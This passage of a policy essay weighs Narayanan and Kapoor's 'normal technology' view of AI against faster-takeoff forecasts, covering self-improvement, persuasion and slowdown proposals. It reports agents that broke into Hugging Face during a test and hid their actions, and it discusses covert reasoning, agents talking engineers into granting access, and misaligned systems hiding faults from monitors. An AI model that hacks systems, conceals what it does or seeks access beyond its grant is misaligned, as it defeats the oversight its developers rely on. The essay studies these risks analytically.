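Narayanan and Kapoor believe the incidents support their continuity hypothesis. The public learned about agents' dangerous behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. People therefore have a chance to respond before more capable agents appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also find the strong public reaction to fairly small harms encouraging, but they say it remains to be seen whether companies will change.

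This use of the evidence has two problems. First, incidents that agents hid successfully would not be on the list, so the known cases will tend to make agents look worse at hiding than they are. The investigators reduced this problem for one week in July by reading about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Second, this kind of monitoring works only as long as agents write out their reasoning honestly, and many safety researchers fear that future agents will learn to reason covertly.

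Early warnings also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's containment measures of 20 July came 55 days after the observations of 26 May, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had noticed its own part in it. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not at first see the significance of the agents' messages. The harm was gradual enough to notice, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but OpenAI did not stop it, even though it was best placed to notice.

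### AI companies as an exception to slow adoption

AI can spread slowly through the economy while the few companies that build it adopt it very quickly. Alexander argues that these companies, governments and the armed forces are the adopters that matter most. AI companies are unusually skilled at using their own models, face little regulation, and can use a new model before anyone else has it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Across the US economy, AI assisted only about 6% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026.

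Most of the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI are weak in an AI company. Its engineers don't have to wait for another firm to turn a model into a product. They can report faults to the people who trained the model and test most code before using it, and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing software. A handful of such companies would barely affect a survey of all businesses, so adoption figures could remain low even if they changed completely.

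Trust may still have grown in stages at Anthropic, since the share of its code written by AI rose over more than a year. But an agent that writes most of a company's code needs access to much of it. AI companies may therefore reach the advanced stages of trust while most of their customers are still trying out simple tasks, and they will do so with the newest and least familiar models.

The 80% figure covers code, but research also includes choosing experiments, waiting for results and deciding what they mean, so the figure does not show that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research. Anthropic also measured it itself and has an interest in showing that its product is useful. Suppose coding takes up 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes the coding five times faster. The coding would then take 8 days, and the whole project would take 68. Even if AI made coding instant, the project would take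 60 days. To speed up research much more than this, AI would have to take over more of the other work or make the experiments faster.

### Would self-improving AI escape the speed limits?

Alexander considers recursive self-improvement his team's most important disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expects this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025 and produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about AI's limits will no longer matter.

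Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander's team agrees that there will be no such moment, but points out that exponential growth is continuous too. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden breaks but is too steep to ski down. So gradual automation doesn't by itself show that people will have time to adapt.

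The two sides disagree more deeply about what a much better model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor believe a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own technical design. They also say the AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that they have found many more unsolved research problems than they had realised.

The argument about outside obstacles is much stronger for economic effects than for safety. A self-improving model would still have to wait for patients to complete a drug trial. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a finished product, a customer or a regulator's approval. The main outside obstacles to such harm are the developer's controls and potential victims' defences, and a more capable model might get past both.

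Faster research would also leave less time to improve those controls. OpenAI needed 55 days to contain behaviour that its staff had already seen. If a substantially better model appeared every two months, the company would finish dealing with one model just as the next arrived. AI could help write and test new safeguards, but staff and managers would still have to recognise a problem and agree to stop valuable work.

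In their 2025 restatement of their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the framework applies even if AI systems begin to improve themselves. But they concede in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so evidence about it matters much more to their argument than their brief treatment of the subject suggests.

Some of the best news for them comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), in which Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. A simple model shows what this means. Suppose one unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce another r units, and each of those has the same effect. The total is then:

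1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

One unit of progress grows to a limit of two units if r is 0.5, and five if r is 0.8. If r is 1.1, the total reaches about 18.5 units after ten rounds and keeps growing. In these terms, Cunningham and colleagues found that r is still below 1.

That fits the lack of any break in Epoch AI's general index in 2026, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual automation. It is less reassuring about the future, because r can change. It would probably rise if AI did more of the choosing and interpreting of experiments, and fall if useful ideas became harder to find or companies ran short of computing power. Even a loop that never sustains itself could overwhelm slow institutions, because at r = 0.8 developers would eventually get five times as much progress from the same initial advance as they would without the loop.

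### Can AI beat people at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if, on its own, it is not much more capable than people who use AI tools. They expect relatively few real-world mental tasks to be like chess, where AI far exceeds human performance. Their two test cases are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

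Their reason is that much of the error in forecasts is unavoidable. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 60% gets an average score of 0.22, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets 0.21. Nobody can do better than that on average, because the outcome is uncertain. If good human teams are already this close to the limit, a far more capable AI could beat them only slightly.

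Alexander accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to place it at the level of today's best forecasters. Political pundits might have seemed close to the limit in 1980, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and improved methods of combining forecasts then beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit, since better data and training can improve forecasts. They think forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of fast calculation give AI no decisive advantage in forecasting, and because people can use new AI tools too.

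This reply makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team can use any AI system, it can copy the AI's forecast and will never do much worse than the AI. The original wording is fairer because it allows only "simple automated tools".

The prediction now looks less secure. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that AI had won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. This is good evidence that AI can compete with very skilled people, but one win doesn't show that it would reliably beat a trained team. Luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. If an AI's true advantage in Brier score were 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, it would take about 400 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large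 an advantage would have to be to count as meaningful.

If AI beat human forecasters more decisively, it would show that human limits are important in a field where Narayanan and Kapoor thought they were not. They would then have less reason to believe that people with AI tools can match AI in other kinds of judgement. But the defeat would not make AI uncontrollable, since predicting elections well does not enable a system to break into a computer.

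### Can AI persuade people to act against their interests?

Persuasion is more directly relevant to control, because people hold passwords and approve permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

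Donating to charity is not clearly against the donor's interest, since someone who gives $10 to a hospital may care more about the hospital than about the money. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in 2025 about an earlier study, in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test may be weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The new result therefore doesn't refute the exact prediction.

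The result does count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that human performance in these fields was already close to the limit. But canvassers raise money for a living, and an AI system was nearly three times as effective, so there was a lot of room for improvement, at least for this task. The AI system's patience could partly explain the result. Narayanan and Kapoor call people's limited patience a minor limitation and were unsure how to allow for it. But a patient AI system would have the same advantage when trying to persuade an employee.

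The prediction is also less useful for judging whether people can keep control of AI, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. An AI agent seeking more access could give an engineer a plausible reason for it, and the engineer might agree, believing this would help the company. Similarly, people who type their passwords into a fake website usually think they are protecting their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI is no better than people at talking someone into knowingly harming themselves, and many employees might still give AI agents access the agents should not have.

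Outside controls can reduce this danger even if people remain just as easy to persuade. If a company requires two people to approve new access, an agent has to mislead both, and least privilege limits what either can grant. Such rules were common in sensitive work long before modern AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that known methods can do much to reduce risk. The rules protect people only if the company applies them to its own experiments as well as its products.

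## Which policy advice holds if the premises fail?

Rules such as requiring two people to approve an AI agent's access are worth having whichever forecast about AI is right. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to favour "robust" policies like these, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their own advice should therefore still be sound if AI spreads fast or capabilities jump.

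### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because it does not require anyone to know in advance which harm will come. They sort the measures into four groups, which can be given short names:

- Social resilience protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens. An example is support for a free press.
- Groundwork builds the knowledge and skills that other measures need. An example is bringing more technical experts into government.
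- Direct defences deal with particular dangers. An example is an early warning system for new AI risks.
- Openness spreads AI, and authority over it, among many companies, users and regulators. An example is the release of open-weight models.

Narayanan and Kapoor call social resilience, groundwork and direct defences "no regret" policies that will help whatever AI becomes. They are less sure about openness, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue openness cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

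Some of these measures are much easier to reverse than others. A government can merge competing regulators and stop subsidising small AI companies, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Any change in policy on open releases therefore has to come before a dangerous model is released, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say what evidence should prompt it.

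### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce them for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and states and large companies can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would then need increasingly harsh measures to achieve the same result.

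In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI.

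"AI as Normal Technology" also objects that nonproliferation makes safety depend on restricting who has powerful models. If someone steals a model's parameters, or a new method makes training much cheaper, the restriction fails and people have few other defences. Nonproliferation also concentrates AI in a few companies. Many products would then share the flaws of the same few models, just as the many machines running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would have the access that much safety research requires.

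Concentration could also give AI systems more power. A developer that doesn't trust its users may want its chatbot to judge whether a request is malicious, and the chatbot could do this better with access to the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that many such decisions would give AI systems the access and autonomy that make them dangerous.

The argument about enforcement is stronger against attempts to keep an existing capability away from attackers permanently than against attempts to delay the next one. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. He argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. If he is right, chips are a physical bottleneck for the most advanced models,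 but Kapoor and Narayanan could still be right that it is temporary, because later models can reach the same level with fewer chips.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Thompson thinks AI's unknown dangers justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Because he doesn't define "extraordinary", Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

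1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has occurred.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before a model's release low on this scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They object much more to licensing that would give a government continuing power over which models anyone may release. Jotwell's review similarly notes that their argument targets aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, not laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

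Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions would escalate, and cite the US government's attempts to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a secret way for it to access encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that every restriction is a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that societies have sometimes agreed to greater government powers, as they did after terrorists began using dynamite.

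The three marks fit misuse much better than accidents during development. When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the harm actually occurred and the developer was directly responsible. A federal law requiring AI companies to isolate such tests properly would have none of the three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria therefore allow quite strict rules on how companies train and test models.

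### The measures in four situations

Diffusion can be slow or fast, and capabilities can improve gradually or suddenly, which gives four situations. The table shows how well the four groups of measures would work in each. It also covers temporary limits on access, such as giving defenders a new model some months before the public gets it.

| Measure | Slow diffusion, gradual gains | Fast diffusion, gradual gains | Slow diffusion, sudden gains | Fast diffusion, sudden gains |
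|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social resilience | Helps, and there is time to build it | Helps, but many workers may need support within a few years | Helps people recover, but does little to stop an attack | Helps, but support may come after the losses |
| Groundwork | Helps, because officials can learn as AI spreads | Helps if the experts are already in place | Helps if officials learn of the jump before the model's release | Helps, but there is little time to start from nothing |
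| Direct defences | Help, because defenders can make repairs gradually | Help, and defenders may adopt AI tools quickly | Help greatly, but slow adopters stay exposed | Help greatly, but defenders may depend on poorly tested AI |
| Openness | Helps, through competition and cheap tools for defenders | Mixed, because competition may also weaken safety | Risky, because attackers can act before most defenders | Very risky, because more systems are exposed and no one can recall a release |
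| Temporary limits on access | Cost more than they gain | Gain little, because rules on how people use AI address the danger better | Help if defenders use the time | Help if defenders use the time, but more customers lose useful tools |

Social resilience, groundwork and direct defences help in all four situations, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that governments would not regret them. One of the direct defences is for governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI, but a hospital that gives an AI agent wide access to its network creates a new danger. The advice is much safer if the agent only searches for flaws and a person decides what to change.

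Fast diffusion mostly makes the same measures more urgent, but sudden gains in capability change which measures are wise. The advice on openness, for example, depends much more on how suddenly capabilities improve than on how fast AI spreads. If they improve gradually, open releases give defenders cheap tools and temporary limits achieve little. If a model suddenly becomes much better at attacking software, releasing it openly at once could be a serious mistake, even if hardly any business has adopted AI.

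### When the right measure comes too late

A measure can be right in all four situations and still take effect too late to prevent harm. Suppose a government programme to secure hospital networks takes 36 months and proceeds at a steady pace. Attackers obtain a dangerous model after 12 months, when the programme has reached a third of the hospitals. If limits on access had delayed the attackers by another six months, the programme would have reached half.

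| Pace of the programme | Hospitals secured without a delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0% | 0% |
| Half speed (72 months) | 17% | 25% |
| Planned speed (36 months) | 33% | 50% |
| Double speed (18 months) | 67% | 100% |

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is the urgent priority because restricting access gains only a few months. They warn that if society relies on restriction instead, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". The table illustrates their warning. If the restriction made officials feel safe and they ran the programme at half speed, only 25% of hospitals would be secure when attackers got the model, compared with 33% at the planned speed with no restriction.

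Supporters of restriction can reply that a few months' delay may give resilience work the time it needs. In the example, the same six-month delay lets the programme secure another sixth of the hospitals at the planned speed, or another third at double speed. Without a programme, the delay doesn't help. So restriction and resilience work best together. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

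The remaining disagreement is about politics. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a government might choose restriction and neglect resilience. A president can restrict companies without Congress, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry. Placing the burden on the companies that create the risk is also satisfying. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has handled poorly. This is a good reason to worry about complacency, but it also makes resilience a less dependable plan. If a government cannot organise the hospital programme, leaving AI companies alone will not protect any hospitals. A limit on access would be easier to justify if the same law funded repairs and set an end date for the limit.

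### What both camps accept

In November 2025, Asterisk published a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team. The statement is useful evidence of which policies people with very different forecasts can accept. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Both sides accept that nobody has solved alignment and that tests will often fail to detect misaligned systems. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They agree that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

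They also agree on several measures for AI companies and governments. Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during training as well as at the end. The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments should employ people who can follow the technology and evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake.

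None of these measures depends on slow diffusion. An auditor can find a dangerous ability during training, before the model has any customers, and a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons matters regardless of how widely people use AI. Both sides also say that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. That view depends somewhat on speed, and they add that they don't want people to push AI into everything as fast as possible.

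The agreement on control may not last, because the AI 2027 team expects outside controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The team also thinks people might one day hand important decisions to AI after rigorous proof that it is safe.

Both sides agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, though only the AI 2027 team expects AI research to produce an explosion of capability. This agreement goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, which treated the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's effects. Governments therefore need information about what happens inside AI companies, which customer surveys will not provide.

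### Creating time by slowing development

Slow diffusion would give institutions time to adapt without anyone having to arrange it. In 2026 several people who build or study advanced AI proposed using policy to create that time. They mainly want to slow the invention of more capable models, not the use of existing ones. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could keep using today's chatbots.

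Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most influential proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He now sees AI speeding up its own development, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

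Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those countries' governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says the plan would not halt training or technical progress.

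On 30 November Amodei added an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline includes risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

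Short waits could add up. If a company replaced its best model every four months, six generations would take 24 months. A wait of two to three months for each generation would add 12 to 18 months if each wait added its full length, which is close to what Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, because engineers could keep working with older models during the waits.

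It is doubtful that companies would slow down voluntarily. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Rodriguez replies that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

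*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but governments were not eager to take over. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leadership dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

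In July, the AI Futures Project published a longer plan, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles.

Kokotajlo thinks a delay of a few months would not be enough. A misaligned system might hide its faults until people could no longer stop it, so developers could not rely on correcting each failure as it appeared. Developers might also have to stop and repeat training several times. He isn't sure even ten years would be enough, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if the world followed the plan.

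*AI 2040* would slow AI research but would not keep diffusion slow. One of its principles is to spread AI widely. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs and payments to all citizens replace lost wages. The plan would give researchers time to work on alignment, but employers, schools and welfare agencies would have to adapt faster than they ever have.

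The plan must also address Kapoor and Narayanan's problem of the breaking dam. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, they could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Under the plan, the parties should then destroy the data centres built since the deal. This is one of the plan's weaker points, because a government that had just abandoned the agreement might well refuse.

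In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their most important essays up to August 2026, and none is a reply to *AI 2040*. But their three marks suggest how they might judge the proposals. Placing evaluators inside AI companies would have few of the marks, particularly now that developers' own tests have caused harm. A compulsory wait before every new generation is more precautionary, and the power to block releases comes close to the licensing they oppose. A decade of international limits would be more precautionary still, though governments could adopt them through an ordinary treaty.

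The waiting period might nevertheless help the normal-technology framework hold. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. A rule that slowed self-improvement would make that discontinuity less likely, or at least delay it. But an extra year or two is short for most institutions. It would be enough time to begin audits like those in Illinois, but not to repeat the EU's work on high-risk systems.
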